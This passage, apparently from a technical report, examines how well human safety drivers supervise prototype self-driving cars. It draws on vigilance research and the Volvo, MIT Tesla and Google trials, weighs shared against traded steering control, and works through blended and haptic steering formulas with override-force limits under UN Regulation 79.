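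The experiment supports part of that conclusion by showing that people miss more when they have more to inspect. But resource depletion also predicts a steeper decline over time in the harder versions, and the differences in steepness were not statistically significant. With 15 people in each version, the experiment may have been too small to detect them.

The participants also had a new car to inspect every few seconds, unlike someone watching an empty motorway. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* describes a simulator study at the Technical University of Munich that began from the opposite concern, that passive monitoring can cause fatigue and reduce vigilance. Workload ratings from real traffic make this plausible. Nine people who supervised a Tesla on a 32-minute motorway route, once in each direction, rated their workload at 19% on average,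 while the students had rated theirs above the midpoint of the same scale.

Giving people more to do has had mixed results in the laboratory. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, Jerison found that watching three displays at once made the decline in attention much worse. Adams and his colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although participants missed many signals throughout. Loeb and his colleagues found that extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level, after which performance got worse.

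Both accounts may apply to the same test driver on the same day, since the driver could be overloaded in a city centre at rush hour and bored on an empty motorway at night. An extra task, such as describing the traffic aloud, might then help on the motorway but add to the overload in the city, so a programme should test a remedy on the kind of road where it intends to use it.

### Sleepiness, distraction and over-trust

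People often use "inattention" for several problems that need different remedies. The vigilance decrement, a decline in attention over time spent monitoring, can affect a driver who is well rested, has put the phone away and knows the software is unreliable.

| Problem | What happens | What an observer in the car might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | The driver keeps watching but detects fewer failures and responds more slowly | Often nothing |
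| Sleepiness | The driver struggles to stay awake | Drooping eyelids, long eye closures |
| Distraction | Another activity takes the driver's eyes or thoughts off the road | Long glances away, a phone in the hand |
| Over-trust | The driver expects the software to deal with a problem that it cannot handle | Sometimes nothing until the driver fails to act |

A driver who trusts the software tends to look at the road less, and a monotonous drive can make a tired person sleepy. But fixing one of these problems may not fix the others, as Victor and colleagues found in 2018 in test-track experiments at Volvo.

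### Drivers who looked but did not act

Victor and colleagues ran three experiments in which 106 people supervised a car travelling at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, a rubbish bag or an inflatable car appeared in the car's path. The 28% crash rate in Pipkorn's thesis comes from the last two experiments, which tested whether reminders and training would help.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 participants to supervise the car but gave them no reminders during the drive. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, one of them for almost 40 seconds. Three reported extreme sleepiness, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, and only one participant steered before it did.

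In the other two experiments, the car did not brake, and participants received a reminder if they looked away too long. With these reminders, none of the 16 people in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds, and none reported extreme sleepiness. Yet five of them hit the rubbish bag, even though all five were looking at the road ahead throughout the last five seconds.

In the third experiment, all 60 participants first took a half-hour class, which explained that the system did not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer around them. Sixteen still crashed. All participants received reminders to watch the road, and half also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of the 30 people who received both kinds of reminder crashed, compared with seven of the other 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seven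 of the nine had their hands on the wheel leading up to the crash.

The researchers call the drivers' mistaken belief that the car would avoid the obstacle an *expectation mismatch*. One participant was about to steer but held back, thinking the car would steer around the bag. Participants who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the others. The researchers think half an hour of smooth driving outweighed what participants had learned in class.

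Trust may not explain everything. Participants gave the ratings after the event, so some may have mentioned trust to explain why they did nothing. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had chosen not to intervene, which was not reckless on a closed track with a rubbish bag ahead. Looking away also mattered to some extent. In the third experiment, 38% of those who crashed glanced away from the road in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash.

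Like test drivers, the participants in the second experiment had already seen their car fail. Fifteen minutes before the bag appeared, the car had drifted slowly into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 participants had let it. Five crashes still happened later. The researchers suggest that experiencing one kind of failure may not prepare people for another, or that trust recovers within 15 minutes. Either would be a problem for a programme that relies on occasional minor faults to keep its drivers wary.

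A warning can make up for much inattention. In *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 drivers played a game on a tablet while the car seemed to drive itself for 4.5 or 14 minutes. They then received a takeover request 9 to 11 seconds before simulated roadworks. None crashed, and they began steering no later than they had when driving manually. The periods of automation were short, but the result suggests that declining attention does the most harm when the automation fails without warning.

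### Tesla drivers on public roads

The strongest evidence that people can supervise automation well comes from owners driving their own cars. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues at MIT examined 18,928 occasions when drivers turned off Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They identified 8,729 "tricky situations" and judged whether the driver had anticipated each one or responded in time. They concluded that the drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning enough attention to supervise the system as required.

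Rei reports in *MIT Study*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, that drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of the situations and responded promptly in another 4.5%. The researchers put the remaining 4.9% under "other" and classified no response as slow and no situation as missed. Rei gives the number of situations as 8,682, slightly fewer than in the abstract.

The researchers found those situations by starting from occasions when a driver had switched Autopilot off. Like California's disengagement records, their count therefore leaves out any problem that a driver overlooked without consequence. If the situations had been a fair sample of everything that could go wrong, the absence of any miss would mean, with 95% confidence, that the drivers missed fewer than about one in 2,900.

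The drivers also had plenty of practice. Rei puts the total distance at 323,384 miles, 34.8% of it on Autopilot. That works out to a tricky situation about every 13 miles of automated driving. At that rate a driver has little chance to become complacent, so the result is most relevant to early prototypes that need frequent intervention. Tesla owners can also choose when to use Autopilot, whereas test drivers follow the company's plan.

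The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argues that the research fell well short of showing that concerns about Autopilot were unfounded. InsideEVs describes a later analysis of drivers' glances around 290 occasions when they switched Autopilot off, which found that they looked away from the road more with Autopilot on than without it. This is consistent with the finding of prompt responses, because a person can look away more often and still respond in time when little is happening. But it means that functional vigilance is different from the constant watching that a test driver's job requires.

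Attention is difficult to measure more directly on the road. Researchers can ask drivers to respond to an artificial signal and record how their responses change during a drive. But when Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues introduced their experiment with four production cars in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, they noted that nobody had yet shown this method to be accurate for partially automated driving on real roads. A driver may also notice the artificial signal and still miss a software failure.

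### What can be inferred about test drivers

None of these experiments measured how well working test drivers detect silent failures over a full shift. The Volvo researchers excluded test drivers, the simulator participants were students with an average age of about 20, and the Tesla drivers were private owners. Any figure for test drivers is therefore extrapolated from results for other people.

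In *Human Factors of Monitoring Driving Automation*, Cabrall (2019) includes hired test drivers among those likely to have difficulty sustaining attention. He points out that supervising automation is hard for the same reasons as laboratory vigilance tasks. Signals are rare and can come at any time from any direction, the person must respond quickly, and the work is long and monotonous.

Experience may protect test drivers to some degree. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which participants practised over several hundred trials until detection became automatic. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. A test driver who has often seen the software brake late for cyclists may come to spot it with little effort. But a new software version can fail in an unfamiliar way, and practice with the old failures may not help.

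Attention declines in professionals too, since Mackworth's research began with trained radar crews whose lives could depend on what they saw. Until a test programme has measured its own drivers, it should assume they will detect fewer failures after the first half-hour than at the start.

Even a modest decline in attention can matter when the driver has little time to react. In the example of the car approaching a stationary lorry at 45 mph, the driver waits for the software to brake and intervenes too late 12% of the time. If an hour of watching slowed the driver's responses by 20%, an assumed figure, this share would double to 24%. If the driver also missed one software failure in ten, about 32% of failures would not be corrected in time. A programme that tested this driver only at the start of the shift would miss this increase and estimate the figure at 12%.

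## Choosing how much control the driver keeps

People who only watch miss more failures as time goes on, so an obvious remedy is to let the test driver do some of the driving. A programme considering this has to decide which part the driver should do, and whether the gain in attention is worth the change in what the test measures.

### Four quantities that make up a share of control

*Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) divides driving into steering, speed control and monitoring, and records who is actually doing each at a given moment, regardless of who is supposed to be. For steering and for speed, the driver and the automation each have a switch, which is on when their input reaches the car, and a weight, which determines how much that input counts. This is more precise than saying that the driver keeps "a third of the control", which has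 no clear meaning. A test programme can build on this scheme and specify any arrangement with four quantities.

The first decision is which tasks the driver keeps. These need not involve the wheel or the pedals. For example, a driver who approves each lane change before the software makes it still helps choose the car's manoeuvres.

The driver may keep a task only part of the time. In the World Economic Forum's *Can cars ever really be driverless?*, the psychologist Michael Nees suggests that automation could hand some control back at regular intervals to keep the driver engaged.

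When both act on the same task, the *strength* of each input matters. A simplified version of the scheme adds the two inputs together:

steering = (driver's weight × driver's input) + (software's weight × software's input)

If both weights are 0.5 and the driver steers 4 degrees left while the software steers 2 degrees right, the car steers 1 degree left.

Finally, the designer must decide *whose input takes precedence in a conflict*, because adding the two can be dangerous. If the driver steers left around a parked lorry and the software steers right, the sum may point the car at the lorry. One possible rule is that a firm push on the wheel switches the software off. Strength and precedence make up each party's *control authority*. In a test car, the driver must be able to override the software in order to be a safeguard against it.

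Lu and colleagues also include the driver's monitoring level, which runs from 0 (asleep) to 1 (fully aware of the traffic). A programme can only try to raise this level indirectly, by choosing the other quantities.

### Five ways to divide the driving

| Arrangement | What the driver keeps | Who prevails in a conflict | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person drives, software only computes | Everything, all the time | The person | The software cannot cause a crash | Shows only what the software would do at each instant |
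| Person steers, software sets speed | Steering and watching | The person, by using a pedal | Regular activity, and no steering faults | Leaves steering and most manoeuvres untested |
| Both steer | Watching and part of the steering | Depends on the weights | The driver can correct the car without switching the software off | The two may work against each other, and the path is not the software's own |
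| Software drives, hands on the wheel | Watching, with light contact | The person, by pushing or braking | The driver can feel a steering fault and respond at once | Attention can drift while the hands stay in place |
| Software drives, hands off | Watching | The person, by taking the wheel or braking | Gives the clearest view of the software's driving | The driver has to reach for the wheel and has nothing else to do |

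When the test driver does all the driving, developers can turn recordings of the drives into simulator scenarios and let the software drive in those. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* describes the results as unsatisfying.

Hands-on supervision was common practice in 2018, when Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* described test drivers with their fingers lightly cupped around the wheel and a foot hovering over the pedals. Whether drivers touch the wheel affects how a company counts its automated miles. In its monthly report for May, Google (2015) defined "autonomous mode" as the software driving while the test drivers are not touching the manual controls. Taken literally, this definition excludes miles driven with fingers resting on the wheel. A programme that wants its drivers to keep their hands on the wheel therefore has to define how much contact it allows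 in a mile it counts as automated.

### The argument for a measured share

The case for leaving the driver some of the work has five premises:

1. The software will sometimes fail silently.
2. A person who only watches catches such failures late.
3. A person who keeps part of the driving stays attentive.
4. The part they keep creates no worse hazard.
5. The test still shows what the software can do.

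If all five are true, a programme should give the driver a share of the control. A larger share makes it easier to keep the driver attentive but harder to learn what the software can do, so the argument supports a share just large enough to hold the driver's attention.

### Silent failures and late detection

A prototype's software will almost certainly fail silently at times, since a company tests it partly to find faults it does not know about. How long a fault stays hidden matters more, and automation can prolong this. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, points out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control. For example, if a tyre slowly loses air and pulls the car to the right, the software may steer slightly left to keep it straight. The test driver sees the car hold its lane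 until the software can no longer compensate.

Bainbridge's central irony is that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. One of those tasks is monitoring the automation. Citing Mackworth's research, she argues that nobody can do this effectively for more than about half an hour.

She also gives a reason other than fatigue for late detection. A computer can take more information into account than a person and decide faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A test driver sees the car getting too close to a queue but does not see that the software stopped tracking the last vehicle two seconds earlier, so even a fully alert driver detects the fault late.

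Some evidence points the other way. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites experiments in which automation improved people's awareness of the traffic when they had a reason to stay attentive, probably because it freed some of their capacity. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on workload and glances away from the road as mixed. A programme should expect a tendency towards late detection, though some drivers on some days will not show it.

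### Whether a kept task holds attention

*Safety Drivers for Robocars* uses the example of cruise control to support the claim that activity keeps people attentive. A driver using it only supervises the speed, but still has to steer constantly and adjusts the speed every few miles. The essay argues that these actions keep the driver alert, and that it is rare to hear of someone failing to brake for slower traffic because cruise control was on.

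The comparison has two weaknesses. First, ordinary cruise control never brakes for anything, so its driver knows exactly when to act, while a prototype brakes for most things and its driver has to discover the exceptions. Second, "rare to hear of" is not a measurement. De Winter and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which drivers went faster with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, than without it.

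Experiments outside driving give some support to the "lumberjack" hypothesis that the more a system automates, the worse people cope when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder. Lu and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which covered 18 experiments. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated the rankings with how well people performed. On a scale from −1 to +1, the correlation averaged +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when people had to resume the task after a breakdown.

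The trade-off was much stronger in the six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected the action. The correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that where breakdowns are a serious concern, people should stay somewhat involved in choosing and carrying out actions. For a test car, this suggests leaving the driver some of the decisions. Having the driver approve a turn across oncoming traffic may help more than having them rest a hand on the wheel, because they have to look for a gap before agreeing.

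These correlations use only rankings, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. Just nine of the experiments measured how people coped with a breakdown, and most participants in the meta-analysis were students working in simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex working environments, which they consider different in kind from simple ones.

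*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which pilots who kept control of releasing a weapon, while the computer found and identified the target, responded faster in a monitoring task than pilots whose system was fully automated. But flying differs from driving, and because the pilots kept an important decision, the result does not show that every kind of activity would have the same effect.

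Bainbridge gives a reason to think it would not. People who control a process by hand notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they use for control, but may be just as poor at noticing changes in other variables. A test driver who keeps the steering will probably notice a drift towards the kerb, but may still overlook that the software has not slowed for a red light. Bainbridge also describes the old practice of making operators write a log to keep them attentive, and notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

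Petermeijer, who co-wrote the debate on shared control, has a similar doubt about drivers who steer along with the automation, since their minds may wander while their hands stay on the wheel. The Volvo experiments give this doubt some support, because reminders to hold the wheel did not prevent crashes. A task left to the driver helps only if it requires the same information as detecting the failure. Steering can help drivers detect lane-keeping faults, and deciding when to enter a junction can help them notice cross traffic that the automation has missed.

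### Google gives up on partial automation

Some developers have concluded the opposite, that a company should stop trying to combine a person with software that can almost drive by itself. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) explains how its predecessor, Google's self-driving car project, came to this view. Fortune (2015) covered the explanation, which was part of the project's monthly report for October 2015.

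In autumn 2012, Google lent its automated Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. The volunteers merged onto the motorway themselves, settled into a lane and switched on the software. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed a promise to do so and knew a camera was filming them.

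They found their commutes less tiring, and one said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But they broke their promise to pay attention. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop so that he could charge his phone. The company concluded that people trust the technology very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to switch in and out of driving.

Google considered adding features to keep drivers engaged. It also looked at research on handing control back to drivers, including a US government study in which some participants took up to 17 seconds to respond to alerts and take over. It decided instead to develop cars that needed no human intervention. The trial was one reason, and the company also wanted to serve people who cannot drive.

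The trial is good evidence that a promise, a warning and a camera are not enough to keep people watching. It is weaker evidence about test drivers, because the volunteers were commuters who were not employed to supervise the car. It is also weak evidence against having the driver share the work, because the volunteers did none of the steering or speed control once the software was on. Google rejected partial automation for customers in favor of a car that needs no driver. That did not solve the problem of supervising the prototype, because Google still needed people in its test cars to watch software that usually worked.

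### Fridman's case for keeping the driver involved

Fridman (2018), in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, argues that a person and an automated system can work together well if engineers design for it. He says that driving is harder than developers of fully automated cars suppose, and that people are very good at it. He replaces the SAE levels with two categories, shared autonomy and full autonomy. Under full autonomy, the software must be "exceptional" at detecting objects, planning and control, because it has to solve the rarest cases, which he puts at about 1%. Under shared autonomy, the software only needs to be "good" at those tasks, but the car must be exceptional at sensing the driver's state, communicating and collaborating.

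Fridman's prototype estimated 30 times a second where the driver was looking, how mentally busy they were and what they were doing. It showed the driver how it perceived the road and how uncertain it was. Drivers could pass control back and forth by speaking or by turning the wheel. A second neural network, trained on how people steered the car, checked the main system.

Test programmes can show the driver what the software has detected, which may reveal a missed pedestrian before the car's movement does. They can also alert the driver when two systems disagree, which can expose a failure the driver would otherwise get no warning of. But the display also draws the driver's attention away from the road, and both systems may miss the same object.

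Other parts of the approach suit a product better than a test. Fridman wants each car to adapt to its driver from the first day. In a test fleet, this would give every car slightly different software, so a mile driven in one car would be weaker evidence about the others. A company that intends to remove the driver also has less reason to perfect the collaboration between driver and car, although it relies on it for safety until then. Fridman offers the prototype as an illustration of his principles, but a comparison of crash rates would support them better.

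### The debate between Abbink and de Winter

Abbink and de Winter have debated shared and traded control in front of their students for ten years, and they set out their positions with Petermeijer in the 2022 paper. They disagree about whether the part of driving that a person keeps creates a worse hazard, though they discuss ordinary drivers rather than test drivers.

Abbink argues for *haptic shared control*, in which the driver and the automation both apply force to the same steering wheel or pedal. The driver continuously feels what the automation is about to do and can correct it without switching it off. In a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation's sensors failed just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing the steering kept the car in its lane, while all those who had left it to the automation ran off the road.

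Abbink accepts that traded control works in aviation, where airlines select and train pilots carefully and put two in the cockpit, and where pilots usually have more time to respond. Companies can also select, train and pair professional test drivers, but these drivers don't get the extra time. Abbink wants the driver and the automation to share control as long as the driver must be able to intervene at any moment. He would switch to traded control once the automation is reliable enough for its manufacturer to take responsibility for it.

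De Winter replies that sharing control still allows human error and brings little benefit. In one simulator experiment, drivers were on average 8.7 centimetres from the centre of a narrow lane when they steered alone and 7.4 centimetres when they shared the steering. They also drove faster with the assistance, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. If the automation starts to change lanes while the driver wants to stay, they will turn the wheel against each other. And when the forces are too weak to feel, the driver may not know whether the system is on. De Winter considers the sensor failure before a curve an extremely unlucky event, too rare to settle whether control should be shared.

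His strongest evidence comes from a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues on steering around a pedestrian in an emergency. The automation sometimes steered correctly and sometimes towards oncoming traffic. De Winter assumes that it would be right in 99% of emergencies and wrong in 1%, and calculates the expected number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies:

| Who steers in the emergency | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
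|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, weak guidance | 228 |

The automation alone has 10 collisions because it crashes only when it is wrong. Sharing control leads to more collisions because drivers often fail to steer correctly even when the automation guides them the right way. According to de Winter, the automation alone would still have fewer collisions than shared control if it were wrong in a quarter of emergencies.

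These figures do not justify a hands-off test driver. The researchers disconnected the steering wheel to let the automation steer alone, and a test driver could not take over in such a car. The calculation also covers only real emergencies, while a prototype may swerve when nothing is in its way. It does support an independent automatic emergency system. Abbink regards such systems as useful protection beyond human ability, but not as a substitute for a driver in normal traffic. Bainbridge similarly concluded that plants that can fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build them if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

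Abbink and de Winter also disagree about whether people are mainly a source of error. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reflection on Bainbridge's paper, describes human variability as an indispensable asset that most solutions in the field depend on. This is plainly true in a test car, because the driver is there to respond to what the designers did not foresee. But variability also makes it harder to predict whether two people will steer the same way in the same situation.

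Petermeijer thinks that each side has chosen its evidence selectively, and that the choice depends on how complex the surroundings are for the software. On a simple road, the software can request a takeover early, and trading control works well. In more complex traffic, nobody knows in advance how much time the driver will have, so he recommends sharing control, or trading it with the driver's hands always near the wheel. In the most difficult city traffic, he thinks the person should drive. He illustrates this with hypothetical curves.

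His rule is awkward for test programmes because it would have the person drive in city traffic, where a robotaxi developer most needs to test its software. A company that departs from the rule should at least have evidence that its software can handle the street where it is being tested.

### How the driver's input changes the test

Suppose a test driver steers while the software controls the speed. The driver moves half a metre to the left to give a cyclist room, and the car passes safely without slowing. The software may have correctly calculated that there was enough space, or it may never have detected the cyclist. If the software had also been steering, it might have hit them. The driver may have prevented a crash, but also removed a situation that could have revealed a fault in the software.

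With shared steering, the company can record what the software commanded separately from what the car did. Comparing the two clearly shows the first disagreement between the driver and the software. After that, the car is no longer where the software would have put it, so the record has the same limitation as one made while a person does all the driving.

A partial solution is to test one function at a time. If the software controls speed while a person steers, the company can test how it responds to queues, traffic lights and cars that cut in along the path the person chooses, and leave steering for later. But the company cannot predict how the complete system will behave by combining the results of separate tests, because braking and steering affect each other in most manoeuvres.

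The company could also let the software drive alone on simple stretches and give the driver more control on difficult ones. This protects the public where the risk is highest. But the miles the software drives alone would then come mostly from simple stretches, so they would not be evidence of how well it handles difficult ones.

Even a driver who only supervises limits what a test can show, because each takeover interrupts the test of the software. Axios reports that the developer Argo AI had a "no heroes" policy for its test drivers. Its president, Peter Rander, said the company wanted the car to "experience life", but that bad things would happen if drivers let it get too close to danger. Any cautious driver therefore keeps the company from seeing some of what the software would have done. A driver who keeps a driving task does this continuously, while one who only supervises does it only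 when taking over, and the company can see each takeover in its records.

### Matching the share to the maturity of the software

*Safety Drivers for Robocars* argues that no system is too poor to test with a driver, because people handle software well when it needs a lot of help. The danger may be greatest when the software is good enough to make even professional drivers complacent but not good enough to drive unsupervised.

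Such a valley exists only if drivers get worse faster than the software gets better, as in this invented example:

| Software | One dangerous failure every | Driver misses | One missed failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature | 10 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 miles |
| Middling | 1,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 50,000 miles |
| Nearly finished | 100,000 miles | 1 in 5 | 500,000 miles |

Software at the middling stage fails 100 times less often than immature software, but the driver is 200 times more likely to miss a failure, so the risk per mile doubles.

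With immature software, the person should do most of the driving. The software can first run without controlling the car, and then control the speed while the person steers. Even a driver who expects trouble may be too slow to correct a sudden swerve, so the claim that no system is too poor is too strong for steering. Before the software steers in traffic, the developer should either show on a closed track that it does not swerve without cause or limit how sharply it can steer.

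*Middling* software must control both steering and speed, or the company will not find the remaining faults. The driver should keep both hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake, and approve the manoeuvres in which a mistake would be worst, such as turns across oncoming traffic. The driver should also drive manually for part of each shift. Bainbridge recommends short periods of manual control to preserve skills, and notes that plant operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Strong shared steering is hard to justify at this stage unless the finished car will also have it, because it changes the software's path and causes the conflicts that de Winter describes.

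When the software is *nearly finished*, the company needs to know how the car behaves without help, so the driver should only watch and intervene when necessary. The driver can touch the wheel lightly as long as this does not affect the steering. A driver in this role is the least likely to catch a given failure, so the programme has to rely more on automatic emergency systems and limits on where the car may go.

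A company should judge a system's maturity separately for each software version and type of road. A major update, or a move from motorways to city streets, can make a nearly finished system immature again, and the driver should then keep more control.

The advice for immature software is the firmest of the three, because it depends mainly on how little time a steering fault leaves the driver. The advice for nearly finished software follows from what the company needs to learn, but no experiment shows when a driver's share of control can safely shrink. The advice for middling software is the least certain, since it rests on experiments with students, pilots and ordinary drivers, and on Bainbridge's observations of industrial plants. A programme can test this advice on a closed track by giving its own drivers the same failures under two arrangements. Both must use the same software, as Petermeijer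 insists for any fair comparison, or the company will not know whether the drivers or the software made the difference.

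## Designing controls that driver and software share

A programme that has the test driver share the steering with the software needs a mechanism to combine their inputs. A programme whose drivers only watch needs one too, because the driver and the software may both briefly act on the wheel during a takeover. Engineers mainly use two mechanisms. In *blended control*, a computer receives both commands and mixes them. In *haptic shared control*, which Abbink favours, the driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel.

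### Blended control can steer into the obstacle

In blended control, a sensor measures how far the driver has turned the steering wheel, and the software calculates the angle it would choose. A computer adds the two together, as in the weighted sum introduced earlier but with weights that total 1, and sends the result to a motor that turns the front wheels:

*u* = *αu*(driver) + (1 − *α*)*u*(software)

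Here *u* is the steering angle the car carries out, *u*(driver) is the driver's angle and *u*(software) is the software's. All three are in degrees of steering-wheel movement, with left positive and right negative. The driver's share of the authority is *α* (alpha), which ranges from 0, where the software steers alone, to 1, where the driver does.

Suppose a van has broken down in the middle of the road, with room to pass on either side. The driver steers 10 degrees left and the software steers 10 degrees right. If *α* is 0.5, the result is:

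0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

Averaging the driver's and the software's steering commands is safe only if every path between them is safe. If one steers left around a van and the other steers right, the average sends the car straight into the van, although either command alone would have avoided it.

If *α* is 0.7, the driver's command counts for more:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

The car now goes left, but less sharply than the driver intended. At 50 km/h, in a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a steering ratio of 15:1, a steady steering-wheel angle of 10 degrees would move the car about 1.6 metres sideways in two seconds. An angle of 4 degrees would move it about 0.6 metres, so a driver who needed 1.5 metres to clear the van would still hit it. To get the intended 10 degrees, the driver would have to turn the wheel about 19 degrees, or 30 degrees if *α* were 0.5.

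The driver has little chance to work out the software's part in a blended command in time. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* that drivers notice it by observing how the car moves afterwards. By then, the driver has already used some of the time budget.

A designer can avoid the worst case by setting *α* to 1 whenever the two commands point in opposite directions or differ by more than a few degrees. The computer then blends only when the driver and the software roughly agree. This makes blending much safer but removes most of the reason to use it in a test car, where the driver matters most when the software is wrong.

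### Haptic shared control and the force needed to override it

In haptic shared control, the software chooses a target angle for the steering wheel, and a motor on the steering column pulls the wheel towards that angle, usually harder the further away it is. The driver pushes or yields, and the wheel settles where the driver's and motor's torques (turning forces, measured in newton metres, N m) balance. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which uses such a system to teach people to drive racing cars, describes this as a closed loop in which the sum of the two torques determines the steering and drivers adjust their own torque to what they feel.

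The simplest guidance works like a spring:

*T*(guidance) = *K* × (*θ*(software) − *θ*)

*T*(guidance) is the motor's torque, *θ* (theta) is the actual angle of the steering wheel and *θ*(software) is the target angle. *K* is the *guidance stiffness*, the torque the motor adds for each degree of difference. To hold the wheel still, the driver must apply an equal torque in the opposite direction:

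*T*(driver) = *K* × (*θ* − *θ*(software))

This leaves out the ordinary effort of turning the wheel, which comes on top.

If the steering stiffness in the van example is 0.2 N m per degree, the driver must apply 20 × 0.2 = 4 N m to hold the wheel 10 degrees left while the motor pulls it towards 10 degrees right. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, this takes 21 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a two-kilogram bag of flour.

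A driver who applies only 2 N m holds the wheel at 0 degrees and hits the van, just as in blended control. Haptic guidance doesn't remove the averaging problem, but the driver feels the resistance immediately and can overcome it by pushing harder, without waiting for a computer to change *α*.

How hard the driver has to push depends on the stiffness:

| Assumed guidance stiffness | Torque to hold the wheel 20 degrees from the target | Force at the rim |
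|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N m per degree | 2 N m | 11 N |
| 0.2 N m per degree | 4 N m | 21 N |
| 0.5 N m per degree | 10 N m | 53 N |
| 1.0 N m per degree | 20 N m | 105 N |

UN Regulation 79, the international rule on steering equipment, limits this force for assistance systems in production cars. The text published by UNECE (2019), the United Nations body for Europe that administers the regulation, requires that the driver be able to override assisted steering at any time by deliberate action. Overriding a corrective or emergency steering function may take no more than 50 newtons, which is 9.5 N m on the wheel in the example. A stiffness of 0.5 N m per degree would slightly exceed the limit. The regulation now has a newer series of amendments, so a programme should check the figure against the version in force. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the amendments under discussion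 in early 2026 concern other matters.

A test programme should aim well below 50 newtons, because its drivers have to override faulty steering quickly and precisely. Lowering the stiffness helps, but spring-like guidance still pulls hardest when the driver holds the wheel furthest from the software's target. The designer can limit this pull by capping the motor's torque. A cap of 3 N m keeps it to at most 16 newtons at the rim, however wrong the target is.

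A driver who shares the wheel with software may not be able to overpower the motor. At the highest assistance level in *Cyber Racing Coach*, the motor is meant to cancel the driver's torque and give the software full control. This may help a learner feel the right line through a bend, but in a test car it would stop the driver from acting as a safeguard. A programme therefore has to measure the override force on the finished car. A 2020 supplement to Regulation 79, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, allows testers to use either a sensor inside the car or an external device such as a steering robot. The external device is the better choice for a prototype, since a fault in the car's own sensor could keep testers from noticing that the wheel is too stiff.

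### Sharing the wheel when the software fails

Haptic guidance has helped drivers avoid crashes when it worked properly. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of touch signals in automated cars, summarises earlier experiments by Abbink, Mulder and their colleagues. In a 2012 experiment, drivers with guidance drove more safely and steered less than drivers without it. In a 2011 experiment, drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it in 15.2% of cases with guidance and in 21.2% when steering alone.

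Those comparisons were with manual driving, but a test programme has to choose between a driver who shares the steering and one who watches the software steer. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison closer to that choice. Twenty-four drivers used a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a country road and overtook slower traffic while other vehicles approached. Drivers could steer but could not use the pedals.

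Each driver completed four drives with haptic shared control and four with traded control. In the traded version, the software steered alone until the driver applied more than 0.2 N m of torque, and then it stopped steering. Every drive included one silent failure, in which the software steered towards a motorcycle. As in a test programme, the drivers knew that the software was still in development and that they had to step in when it behaved unsafely.

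Drivers who shared the steering with the software responded sooner (by 1.33 standard deviations), had lower peak steering torque (by 0.57) and kept a longer minimum *time to collision* (by 0.35). Time to collision is the time until impact if both vehicles carried on as they were. But sharing did not clearly reduce how much the driver and the software pushed against each other, and the car's path was no smoother.

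The largest of these differences, in the driver's response time, is also the least certain because the researchers measured it differently in each version. They looked for opposing torques in the shared version and for a change of authority in the traded one. A driver already holding the wheel resists a sudden movement before making any decision, so the shared version may register a response earlier. The longer time to collision is better evidence because the researchers measured it the same way in both versions.

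The experiment does not show whether sharing control keeps people attentive. Each drive lasted less than two minutes and contained a failure, so the participants had no chance to become complacent. George and colleagues also kept both versions simple, without warnings or takeover requests. They treat their results as preliminary because the 24 participants were similar young adults. The study suggests only that test drivers who are already steering may correct a steering fault earlier than those who have to start.

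### Smoother takeovers, except for some drivers

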